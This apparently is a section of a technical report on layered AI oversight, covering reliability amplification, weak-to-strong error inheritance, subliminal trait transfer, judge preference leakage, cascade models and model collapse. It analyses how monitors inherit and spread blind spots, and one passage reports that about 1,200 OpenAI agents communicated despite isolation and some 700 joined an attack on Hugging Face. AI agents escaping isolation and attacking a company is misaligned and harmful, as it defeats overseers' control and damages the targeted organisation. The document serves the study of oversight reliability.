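### Lowering the error rate in every round

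The model includes nothing to reduce the risk of failure from one step to the next. In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed **reliability amplification** to do this in iterated amplification, which combines many calls to the current model. If each call has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, and one bad call is enough to make the result bad, a combination of ten calls fails almost 10% of the time. The next model learns from that combination, so it starts with the higher failure rate. Even a failure rate that began at one in a million would exceed one half after six such rounds.

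In reliability amplification, three copies of the model discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each copy can then approve any number of the proposals, and the system takes one with the most approvals. If good copies can always recognise a good proposal, the vote goes wrong only when at least two of the three copies are bad. If each copy is independently bad with probability ε, this happens with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 0.03% when ε is 1%.

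Whether this is enough depends on the initial failure rate. Suppose each round takes such a vote on each of ten calls and then combines the ten results. A failure rate of 1% falls to 0.3% after one round and 0.03% after two, but a failure rate of 5% rises to 7% and then 13%. The break-even rate is about 3.5%.

The vote also reduces capability, because the copies spend time criticising one another's proposals instead of working on their own. Each round must therefore gain more capability than the vote loses. Christiano thought this plausible but far from certain. He also noted that the good copies must be able to agree. If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and the good copies cannot agree on one, the vote may fail to identify the bad answer. A bad copy much more capable than the others could also sway the result.

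The benefit of voting also depends on the copies failing independently. Suppose that each of three copies still fails on 1% of questions, but that all three fail together on one question in a thousand. The vote then fails on about 0.12% of questions, and a combination of ten such votes fails on about 1.2%, which is higher than the original 1%. On questions that each copy gets wrong more often than not, voting raises the failure rate even if the copies are independent, for example from 60% to 65%. Copies of a single trained model are especially likely to share such weaknesses.

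### Whether certificates for successive supervisors can add up

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no tower of supervisors can provide a lasting guarantee of safety. The argument rests on Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

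Gumbau Mezquita applies the theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. A rewrite preserves a program's status if the program is safe both before and after, or unsafe both before and after. For certain kinds of rewrite, the paper proves, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its status is preserved. Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and decide whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite, and argues that the same limit applies to supervisors. A supervisor able to judge a general system must, on this argument, be general too, so its own future reliability is just as undecidable, and adding another supervisor only moves the problem up a level.

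The conclusion about programs already known to be safe does not follow from the proof. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rewrite removes its answers to all inputs except 0. No algorithm can decide for every program whether this rewrite preserves its safety status, because no algorithm can always tell whether the original program was safe. But for a program already known to be safe, the answer is always no, because the rewrite makes it unsafe.

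The conclusion does hold for some other rewrites. Suppose a program is safe if it answers input 0, and the rewritten version first runs the old program on input 1 and answers input 0 only if that run finishes. A program that answers input 0 may or may not finish on input 1, and no algorithm can decide which for every program. Forecasting safety is therefore impossible for some kinds of self-modification and trivial for others.

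The result about towers also assumes that every supervisor keeps rewriting itself. A supervisor can be general without doing so, and a developer can freeze it after training. Rice's theorem rules out only an algorithm that answers correctly for every program, but a developer needs an answer about one model and can reject that model if no proof is available. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed, finite system can in principle be checked, that restricting the permitted rewrites can avoid the theorem, and that no general theorem settles whether a particular system will fail.

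A chain of oversight steps that each carry a small chance of error can still have a positive chance of never failing, if the error rates shrink fast enough. Let δₙ be the probability that step *n* fails, given that no earlier step has. The probability that an endless chain never fails is then (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)(1 − δ₃)…. Scrivens (2026) points out in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that this product stays above zero if the error rates have a finite sum. With a constant error rate of 5%, the chance of getting through 50 steps without a failure is only 8%, and it continues to fall towards zero as the chain grows.

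Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, turn this into a procedure. A Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test on fresh data and divide a fixed error allowance among all future tests. With a total allowance of 5%, for instance, test *k* may have an error rate of 5%/[*k*(*k* + 1)], which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. The probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is then at most 5%, however many tests are run. The tests need not be independent, but each test's error rate must stay within its limit regardless of what happened before it.

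Stricter tests need more evidence. Under one sufficient condition from Wu and colleagues, about 2,400 paired comparisons at the first attempt, and 5,000 at the hundredth, are enough for a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.1 on a score from 0 to 1. Mistakes soon get through when tests are looser. In an experiment with 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each, 76.5% of the runs adopted at least one change that was not an improvement when changes were screened quickly on eight tasks.

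Scrivens identifies a second problem, which arises when safe and unsafe changes look similar to the gate. Such a gate can wrongly accept fewer unsafe changes only by rejecting more safe ones. In an example where the two groups lie one standard deviation apart, a gate with a total error allowance of 1 over a million steps would accept at most about 87 of a million safe changes. A gate that accepts only changes proven safe avoids this trade-off, and Scrivens estimates that it could accept about 500,000. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, a gate of this kind accepted 35% of the safe changes, but its guarantee depended on estimated values.

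Limits on the task can also make a guarantee possible. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, without such limits, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else. If the evaluation is bounded and the number of proposals is finite, exhaustive checking can do both, but only as measured by the evaluation's score. Accepted changes can raise that score in every round while the true score falls.

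The guarantee by Wu and colleagues also requires the test, its data and its record of the error allowance to stay out of the changing system's reach. If the test changes, it needs a new argument for its validity. Nested scalable oversight replaces the overseer at every step, so certificates from earlier steps do not automatically apply to the new overseer's judgements. A developer could keep a fixed external test throughout the chain, or could validate each new overseer separately and count the risk of error against the same allowance. Without one of these measures, the guarantee does not extend to the next step, although Gumbau Mezquita's proof does not show that a lasting guarantee is impossible.

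## How a layer inherits the errors of the layer that trained it

The chain model treats each oversight step as a success or a failure, but a training link usually has a mixed result, because the new layer copies some of its supervisor's mistakes and corrects others. In the fault tree for the three-layer stack, the probabilities of the shared faults F0, F1 and F2 depend on the amount of copying, which varies greatly with the kind of mistake.

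### Random errors and wrong rules

Suppose layer 1 approves 10% of bad outputs and layer 2 learns from its verdicts. If the misses are random, most similar outputs still have the right label. For example, layer 2 might see 25 commands that delete backups, with two or three wrongly labelled as safe. If each label independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the probability that most of the 25 are wrong is about one in six million. If layer 2 follows the majority, it learns the correct rule and becomes more accurate than layer 1.

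Now suppose layer 1 rejects every bad output except commands that switch off logging, which make up 10% of bad outputs. Its miss rate is still 10%, but all 25 examples of these commands are mislabeled, and 25,000 examples would be mislabeled too. If layer 2 can tell these commands from others, it will learn to approve them. Its miss rate given that layer 1 has missed is then close to 1, whereas it would be close to 0 if layer 1's misses were random.

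*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) points out that a supervising model's label depends only on the input, so its mistakes do not come from a separate random process. They can still act like noise if they follow a pattern that the student cannot learn. Whether an error averages out therefore depends on the student as well as the supervisor.

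### The weak-to-strong experiments

In 2023 Burns and colleagues tested this kind of link with models from the GPT-4 family. The supervisors were small models trained on correct labels. For comparison, they also trained a separate copy of each larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure was the **performance gap recovered**:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

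If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, recovery was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Recovery was lowest when the models had to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, a task close to real oversight. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap on this task and almost never more than 20%.

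In chess, accuracy kept rising with student size when two intermediate-sized models were trained between the first supervisor and the final student, but it levelled off when the supervisor trained the student directly. In preliminary tests, the same method helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences. Burns and colleagues found this unsurprising, since chess was the only setting in which a wider gap between supervisor and student reduced recovery. Adding training layers therefore does not reliably reduce inherited errors.

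The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap, but finding the peak required correct labels.

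Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy those mistakes. Adding a training term that rewarded students for confidence in their own answers reduced copying further. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

This is encouraging for stacks in which each layer is more capable than the one below, but Burns and colleagues gave a reason why the result might not hold for future models. Their large models had not been trained to predict small models' answers, while a future model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes. They tested an extreme case by inserting the supervisor's verdict into every question, which made it trivial to copy. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

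The large models' original training data might also have included some of these tasks, which would make the right answers easier to draw out. An image experiment avoided this problem by using students whose original training included no classification labels. The supervisor, an old image classifier called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. The stronger of two students reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, so it too recovered a substantial part of the gap.

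A smaller experiment separated random errors from systematic ones. The students were simple linear classifiers that answered science questions using features from a language model. Each supervisor used only some of the same features, so a student could reproduce its supervisor's errors exactly. Students trained on these supervisors' labels were only slightly more accurate than the supervisors. When Burns and colleagues took correct labels and flipped them at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisors' labels, students became much more accurate than the labels they were trained on. They also added random flips to the labels of one of the original supervisors. The student came close to that supervisor's accuracy before the flips, so it had removed most of the added noise but not the supervisor's own mistakes.

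### When a student can correct its supervisor

Lang and colleagues explain how a student can avoid copying a wrong label when many similar examples are labelled correctly. If the student tends to give similar examples the same answer, copying the mistake would make it get many of those other examples wrong too. That would raise its error on the training labels by more than matching the wrong label would lower it, so training favours the correct answer.

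The same supervisor can therefore produce very different students. In one example, a supervisor labels a text as positive if it contains "incredible", labels it as negative if it contains "horrible", and leaves all other texts unlabeled. A student that only counts words can reproduce these two rules perfectly and learn nothing else. But a student that starts from a representation of each sentence's meaning is more accurate than the rules on the texts they label, and reasonably accurate on the rest.

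Lang and colleagues prove that a developer can check the condition on neighbours from a finite sample, and their limited experiments suggest that it holds on real data. But it would fail for the commands that switch off logging if layer 1 mislabels all of them, because the nearest neighbours of each mistake would also be mistakes. On this theory, errors are most likely to survive training when they fill a whole region of similar cases.

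Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a figure on the correction. Their measure is the **misfit**, the average squared difference between the trained student's outputs and its supervisor's. For tasks with numerical answers, they proved that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where both errors are average squared differences from the truth. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 3, the student's error is at most 2.

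The proof is geometric. Training selects the function closest to the supervisor's from the set the student can represent. The theorem assumes that this set contains the truth and is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in it is also in it. The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each. If the truth lies slightly outside the set or the data are limited, the bound needs extra error terms.

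*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, which is closer to an overseer's task of approving or rejecting. When the student's functions do not form a convex set, the extended result applies to a weighted mixture of several strong models, with an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

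A student that reproduces its supervisor perfectly has zero misfit and has corrected none of the supervisor's errors. Close agreement between a new layer and the layer that trained it is therefore poor evidence that the new layer is sound, though a developer might find it reassuring. Disagreement does not prove that the student has corrected errors either, because a student that cannot represent the truth may disagree with correct labels.

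### An exact result for linear students

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) replaces the inequality with an exact formula for a simpler student, one that can represent any weighted sum of a fixed set of features. Given unlimited data, this student learns the weighted sum closest to its supervisor's labels, called the projection of those labels onto the representable space.

The supervisor's error then splits into two parts. One part, e_in, lies inside the representable space, and the other, e_out, lies at right angles to it. Writing ‖e‖² for the average squared size of an error,

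supervisor's risk = ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²

student's risk = A + ‖e_in‖²

Risk here means average squared error against the truth. The floor, A, is the risk the student would have even with correct labels, because the truth may lie partly outside the space of functions it can represent. The student inherits all of e_in, the part of the supervisor's error inside that space, and none of e_out, the part outside it, so it improves on its supervisor only if ‖e_out‖² exceeds A.

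Suppose a supervisor scores commands for danger, and its scores are too low for commands that have long comments or are sent at weekends. A student whose features include comment length but not the date will learn the comment error in full. The weekend error will average out, provided the date is unrelated to the student's features.

Li and Cai show how much this matters with two pairs of supervisors. In both pairs, one supervisor has a squared error of 8 and the other has 2, so the average is 5. The floor is 2. Each supervisor trains its own student.

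| Pair | Supervisor's squared error | Part the student can represent | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| First | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **First, average** | **5** | **1** | **3** |
| Second | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Second | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Second, average** | **5** | **4** | **6** |

Students do better on average than their supervisors in the first pair, where the large error lies outside the representable space, and worse in the second, where it lies inside. Choosing the more accurate supervisor in the first pair would produce the worse student, even though the other supervisor has four times the error.

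With a floor of 2, a single supervisor with a squared error of 5 could produce a student with a risk anywhere from 2 to 7. A developer therefore cannot determine how accurate layer 2 will be from the accuracy of layer 1 alone. The developer would also need to know how much of layer 1's error layer 2 can represent, which cannot be determined from unlabelled examples alone.

The result is exact only for squared error, and only when the student's outputs depend linearly on its training labels. Training only the last layer of a neural network can satisfy the linearity condition, but ordinary fine-tuning adjusts many layers, which the theory covers only as a linear approximation. Li and Cai's experiments all used synthetic data. Squared error is also different from a miss rate, since an oversight layer's scores can shift without changing which outputs it approves.

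Even some linear students do not fit the formula. Many training methods deliberately shrink a student's outputs towards zero to prevent overfitting. In an extreme case, the right answer is 1 and the student halves its supervisor's answer. The student then answers 0.5 when the supervisor is right, and answers correctly when the supervisor wrongly says 2. The supervisor's mistake cancels the student's own, so A is no longer a lower bound.

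### From one link to a chain

The formula covers only one layer trained on another. Extending it to a chain of layers is an inference that Li and Cai neither stated nor tested. Suppose layer 1 gives danger scores that are too low for four unrelated kinds of commands, and each mistake adds 1 to layer 1's squared error. Layers 2 and 3 are linear students with different features.

| Commands that layer 1 scores too low | Can layer 2 represent the mistake? | Can layer 3? | Layers with the mistake |
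|---|---|---|---|
| Those with long comments | Yes | Yes | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Those sent at weekends | Yes | No | 1 and 2 |
| Those involving large files | No | Yes | 1 |
| Those from new users | No | No | 1 |

Layer 3 could represent the mistake about large files but never learns it, because layer 2's labels no longer contain it. The error that began in layer 1 shrinks from 4 to 2 and then to 1. Every later layer can represent the one remaining mistake, and all three layers make it, so none of them will catch it. Training has removed the mistakes that another layer might have caught. If those mistakes were related to the layers' other features, they might shrink from one layer to the next instead of disappearing, but training would still selectively keep the mistakes that the layers share.

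A layer's own miss rate can be misleading when it inherits errors from the layer that trained it. Suppose layer 1 misses 100 of 1,000 bad outputs, and 40 of these misses follow a rule that layer 2 learns. Layer 2 catches the other 60 but misses 20 outputs that layer 1 caught. Its miss rate is 6%, an improvement on layer 1's 10%. If the two layers failed independently, 0.6% of bad outputs would get past both, but 4% do because both layers miss the same 40.

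The linear model predicts that capable students copy more of their supervisor's mistakes than they did in the main experiments by Burns and colleagues. If a linear student can represent everything its supervisor can, and has unlimited data, it reproduces the supervisor exactly, including its mistakes. If every layer in a stack met these conditions, no layer after layer 1 would correct anything. The linear classifiers in the science-question experiment came close to copying their supervisor exactly, but in the main experiments the larger models copied fewer mistakes.

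This is probably because the formula depends only on what a student can represent, not on how easily the student learns it. With limited training data, a large model may learn the right rule before it learns a smaller model's errors. That advantage would shrink if developers trained the large model for longer, or if the errors were as easy to learn as the right rule. Each layer can also add its own errors that later layers inherit, so a chain's total error may not fall.

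### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The inherited errors described so far are visible in the training labels to someone who knows the right answers. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also inherit a trait from data that shows no sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design, in which researchers instruct a supervising model to show some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it generate something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences. They then train a student model on the numbers. The data never mention cats, but the student sometimes acquires the preference, which can show in its answer to a question about its favourite animal.

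Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also observed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose weights are public. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) then found it in another open model, Gemma-3-4B-it.

The same could happen in an oversight stack. Even if a developer checked every label that layer 1 produced and found no mistakes, layer 2 might still pick up a tendency that layer 1 had never displayed in those labels. But the trait in these experiments was a fondness for cats rather than a habit of approving dangerous commands, and the supervisor had explicit instructions to show it. The experiments show that a trait can be passed on this way, but not how often an overseer's blind spots would be.

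The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and restricts how a model's weights can change. If that is correct, a developer could influence what a layer inherits by choosing a different training method. The explanation is harder to check for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 because OpenAI does not disclose the details of its fine-tuning service.

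### Judges that favour students of their own data

Inherited traits can also affect how other models judge a student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model gives higher marks to students trained on its own outputs. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of a smaller model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another on two benchmarks with 1,305 questions in total.

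The score measures how far the win rate a student receives from its related judge exceeds the average of its win rates from both judges, as a percentage of that average. If each of two students won 60% of comparisons according to its own judge and 40% according to the other's, the score would be 20%. With Mistral 7B as the student, the average score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. With the larger Qwen 2.5 14B, the scores were 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%, respectively.

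A high score shows that the source of a student's training data can change the marks it receives. It does not show which judge is right, because the main experiment had no human verdicts to compare with. A score near zero does not prove that the judges are fair, since two judges with the same bias would also produce it.

Li and colleagues also tested a chain of two training links. A Mistral model learned from a large model's answers, then generated the training data for a new Mistral student. The original large model helped judge that student. The table gives average scores for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair and for judges with weaker connections to the data.

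| Connection between the judge and the source of the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge generated the data itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers generated it, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers generated it, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge generated it | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but a different series generated it | 2.8% |

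The preference was almost as strong after two links as after one, even when the prompts changed. This fits the linear model, in which a student that can represent everything its supervisor has learned filters out nothing. Both students in the chain started from the same base model, so a chain of dissimilar models might weaken the effect more.

Much of what the students inherited seems to have been superficial. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, the score for GPT-4o and a newer Gemini judge fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting reduced it to 9.8%. The smallest students in three model families had the highest scores, and Li and colleagues suggest that small models may learn little beyond such recurring surface features. If larger students do inherit less, that would also be consistent with the weak-to-strong results.

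The score also depended on how the students were trained. The 23.6% score came from students that learned to imitate a large model's answers, but the score was 5.2% when students learned first from human-written answers and then from the large model's choices between pairs of answers. A layer trained on its supervisor's verdicts may therefore inherit less of the supervisor's style than one trained on the supervisor's full answers, although the score does not measure how many errors of judgement pass through the verdicts. Mixing in data from other sources reduced the preference roughly in proportion, and no safe threshold appeared.

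The judges favoured these students, but apparently not because they recognised their answers. When asked to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as random guessing. A small classifier trained to tell the three students' answers apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the text did contain signs of which student wrote it. Asking a judge whether an answer came from a related model is therefore a poor way to find out.

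## How a fault spreads through many layers

A failure is cascading when it makes the next failure more likely. If all three layers in the example start from a base model with the same blind spot, they fail together, but the failure isn't cascading because none has affected the others. If layer 1 learns a wrong rule and layer 2 learns it from layer 1, the fault has cascaded. A layer sometimes corrects the mistakes of the layer that trained it, so a cascade can stop partway up the stack.

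### A model with two probabilities

The simplest model treats every layer as either sound or faulty. A faulty layer has a lasting defect, such as approving every command of some dangerous kind, rather than an occasional slip. A sound layer produces a faulty successor with probability *a*, and a faulty layer does so with probability *b*. If q(k) is the probability that layer *k* is faulty, then

q(k+1) = a × (1 − q(k)) + b × q(k) = a + (b − a) × q(k)

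As the number of layers grows, this probability approaches a/(1 − b + a).

Suppose layer 0 is sound, *a* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.9. Layer 1 is faulty with probability 0.02, layer 2 with probability 0.038 and layer 3 with probability 0.053. The probability reaches 0.12 at layer 10 and never exceeds 0.17.

The first three layers are all faulty with probability 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0162. Assuming that each layer independently has a 2% chance of a fault gives 0.000008, about 2,000 times too low. Using each layer's actual fault probability (0.02, 0.038 and 0.053) but still assuming independence gives 0.00004, about 400 times too low.

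Extra reviewers add little protection in this model. If every layer reviews the same outputs and the scheme fails only when all of them are faulty, each extra layer lowers the risk by only a tenth. With ten reviewers, the probability that all are faulty is 0.0077, about half the probability with the original three.

The table keeps *a* at 0.02 and varies *b*.

| Probability that a fault passes on (b) | Layer 10 is faulty | Limit for a very long stack | Layers 1 to 3 are all faulty |
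|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (independent layers) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.000008 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.013 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.016 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.020 |

The chance of recovery, 1 − b, is the probability that a faulty layer produces a sound successor. Without recovery, the stack becomes the chain in which every step must succeed, and a long enough stack is almost certain to go wrong. With a 10% chance of recovery, a run of faulty layers lasts ten layers on average.

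The limit depends only on the ratio of *a* to the chance of recovery, so either halving *a* to 0.01 or doubling the chance of recovery to 0.2 reduces it from 0.17 to 0.09. In a short stack, preventing faults helps more than improving recovery, because a fault has few chances to disappear. Halving *a* lowers the probability that the first three layers are all faulty from 0.0162 to 0.0081, while doubling the chance of recovery lowers it only to 0.0128.

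The influence of the trusted source also fades slowly. If layer 0 were faulty, layer 10 would be faulty with probability 0.40, compared with 0.12 if layer 0 were sound. More than a quarter of the initial difference would remain after ten rounds of training.

The model assumes that all faults are equally easy to copy, which is unlikely because students treat random errors and wrong rules very differently. Suppose that half of all faults always pass to the next layer and the other half never do. The average value of *b* is then 0.5, so the model predicts that about 3% of faults survive five training links, but half of them actually survive. A value of *b* measured over one link can therefore badly underestimate how far the most persistent faults spread.

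### When one layer trains several others

A developer might use one overseer to train several others, each for a different task. A **branching process** describes how a fault spreads in that case by counting the new faults it causes, then the faults those cause, and so on. Dobson, Carreras and Newman applied this model to networks such as power grids in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure* (2004).

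The most important quantity is λ, the average number of new faults that each fault causes. If a layer trains *m* successors and each inherits a fault with probability *b*, then λ = m × b. One original fault produces an average of λⁿ faulty layers in the *n*th generation.

If λ is below 1, the cascade is certain to die out, and it contains 1/(1 − λ) faulty layers on average, including the first. If λ is above 1, the cascade may still die out early, but it can continue without limit. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes how cascade sizes differ below and above this threshold. Near the threshold, sizes vary enormously and no size is typical. Above it, cascades are either small, because they stop early, or very large.

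In a single chain with *b* at 0.9, λ is also 0.9, so every fault eventually disappears. The long-run probability of 0.17 comes from new faults that replace the old ones. If each layer trains two successors instead, λ is 1.8. The fault dies out only if both successors either recover or start cascades that die out themselves, so the probability *s* of dying out satisfies

s = (0.1 + 0.9s)²

The smaller solution, 0.012, is the probability that the fault dies out, so the fault has almost a 99% chance of continuing indefinitely. With two successors per layer, it is certain to die out only if *b* is 0.5 or lower.

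This calculation assumes that the two successors inherit the fault independently. If either both inherit it or neither does, λ is still 1.8, but the probability that the fault dies out rises from about 1% to 11%. Successors trained on the same labels could well behave this way, so an estimate of λ alone does not determine the risk.

Branching does not make any particular layer more likely to be faulty. After ten generations of doubling, the original faulty layer has 1,024 descendants in the newest generation, and about 357 of them (35%) carry its fault. A fault has the same 35% probability of surviving ten links in a single chain. But the probability that at least one descendant carries the fault is far higher, so branching matters most when one faulty overseer anywhere in the system is enough to cause the top event.

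### Evidence from power grids

Engineers can estimate the average spread of failures in a power grid from outage records. Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, did this with nine years of records from a system of about 200 lines, and used a branching process to predict how many lines would fail in total. The number of lines in a grid limits the size of a cascade, so Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki (2010), in *Testing Branching Process Estimators of Cascading Failure*, adjusted the estimate for cascades that reach a maximum size. A stack with a fixed number of overseers has a similar limit.

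In *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (2015), Dobson, Carreras and colleagues sorted 10,942 automatic outages from one North American utility into cascades. They started a new cascade after a gap of at least an hour between outages, and a new generation within a cascade after a gap of more than a minute. Of the 6,687 cascades, 84% stopped after the first generation.

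In the utility's counts, only 16% of first generations of outages led to a second, but about 55% of later generations led to another. Early outages may have weakened the grid and made further ones more likely. Or some cascades may have been more likely to spread from the start because they began in worse conditions, such as a storm. Similarly, if many successive overseers are faulty, the faults may be getting worse as they pass upward, or the first fault may have been unusually easy to copy.

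The outages also often moved beyond neighbouring lines. In 60% of successive generations the next failure was on a line farther away, in 23% the same line failed again, and in 17% a neighbouring line failed. A map of the direct connections would therefore have been a poor guide to where the next failure would occur.

A diagram of training and review links may likewise omit some of the ways AI systems influence one another. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another although they were meant to be isolated, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

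### Where the comparison with a grid fails

The mathematics of branching also applies to AI overseers, but the cause of the cascade is different. In *Probabilistic Load-Dependent Cascading Failure with Limited Component Interactions* (2004), Dobson, Carreras and Newman model component failures that increase the load on other components, making them more likely to fail. A faulty overseer supplies wrong labels that the next layer learns from, usually without adding to that layer's load. Spare capacity can protect a power grid, but it would not protect layer 2, which would learn the same wrong rule even if it were faster or less busy.

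Once engineers restore a failed power line, it can carry power again and relieve the others. Correcting layer 1, by contrast, does not fix layers 2 and 3, which keep the wrong rule until someone retrains them. The developer also has to discover the fault first. A failed line stops carrying power, but a faulty overseer keeps approving and rejecting outputs, and most of its verdicts may still be right.

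Load can shift in an oversight scheme that includes human reviewers. If an automated reviewer starts referring far more cases to them, they have less time for each and are likely to miss more. This cascade closely resembles one in a power grid, and extra reviewers could prevent it.

### Model collapse

Researchers first studied repeated training on model outputs in systems that generate text or images, rather than in overseers. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described **model collapse**, the deterioration of models trained on data from earlier models. At first, small errors accumulate and the outputs drift from the original data. Later, rare kinds of output disappear. They observed this in two kinds of simple statistical model and in the language model OPT, and concluded that developers must add fresh human data from time to time.

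Rare cases can disappear by chance. Suppose a model trains on 5,000 examples produced by its predecessor, and one in 5,000 of the predecessor's outputs is of a certain kind. There is a 37% chance that the training set contains none of that kind. If the new model then stops producing it, no later model can learn it from its predecessor's outputs. In the two-probability model, this would be a fault with no chance of recovery. Such losses matter for oversight because the most dangerous outputs may also be among the rarest.

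### Code models that review their own training data

The two-probability model has no reviewer between one round of training and the next. A reviewer that removed bad training examples would prevent some faults and help a model recover from others. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tests whether such filtering works when a model repeatedly learns from programs it has written.

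They used four models with between 1.1 and 7 billion parameters: SantaCoder, StarCoder2-3B, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and Code Llama-7B. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a review policy selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection for 3,000 steps. The policies were:

- **No review.** Every program was accepted.
- **Compilation.** A program had to compile, which means that Python could read it as valid code.
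- **Length and repetition.** A program had to contain at least 50 tokens, or pieces of text, and not repeat itself too much.
- **Own predictability.** The model wrote 20,000 programs and kept the quarter that it found most predictable, measured by a quantity called perplexity.
- **Own verdict.** The model wrote 20,000 programs and kept the quarter for which it most strongly favoured the word "good" over "bad".

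Compilation and the length rule are external checks, because their standards stay the same when the model changes. The last two policies are self-review. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed all the tests in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two collections of short programming problems.

| Model and test | Start | No review | Compilation | Length and repetition | Own predictability | Own verdict |
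|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | 17 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| SantaCoder, MBPP+ | 29 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| StarCoder2, HumanEval+ | 27 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| StarCoder2, MBPP+ | 49 | 17 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval+ | 37 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 58 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Code Llama, HumanEval+ | 29 | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 16 |
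| Code Llama, MBPP+ | 39 | 21 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 15 |

Every score fell, and no policy was consistently better than the others. The eight scores averaged 36% at the start and between 9% and 11% after five rounds under every policy, including no review. Using the models' own verdicts gave the best HumanEval+ score for three of the four models, while skipping review gave the best MBPP+ score for two. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of harder problems, Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 23.8% to below 1% under every policy.

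The compilation check did improve the programs it targeted. In a sample of 500 programs, the share that either ran or failed only because a software library was missing fell from 55.4% in the first round to 34.6% in the fifth when there was no review. With the compilation check, it was still 89.4% after ten rounds. But a program can compile and run without doing what the user asked, and none of the external checks tested for that. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about stronger external checks, such as comparing each program's output with correct answers.

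Adding a little outside data did not help either. In a separate comparison, a model trained without review kept 36% of its starting score after five rounds. It kept 25% with a filter based on whether programs ran, and 18% when Song and colleagues also made 5% of the training data fresh, verified examples. This suggests that such a small amount may not be enough, but it does not refute the advice to add human data, since a larger share might have worked.

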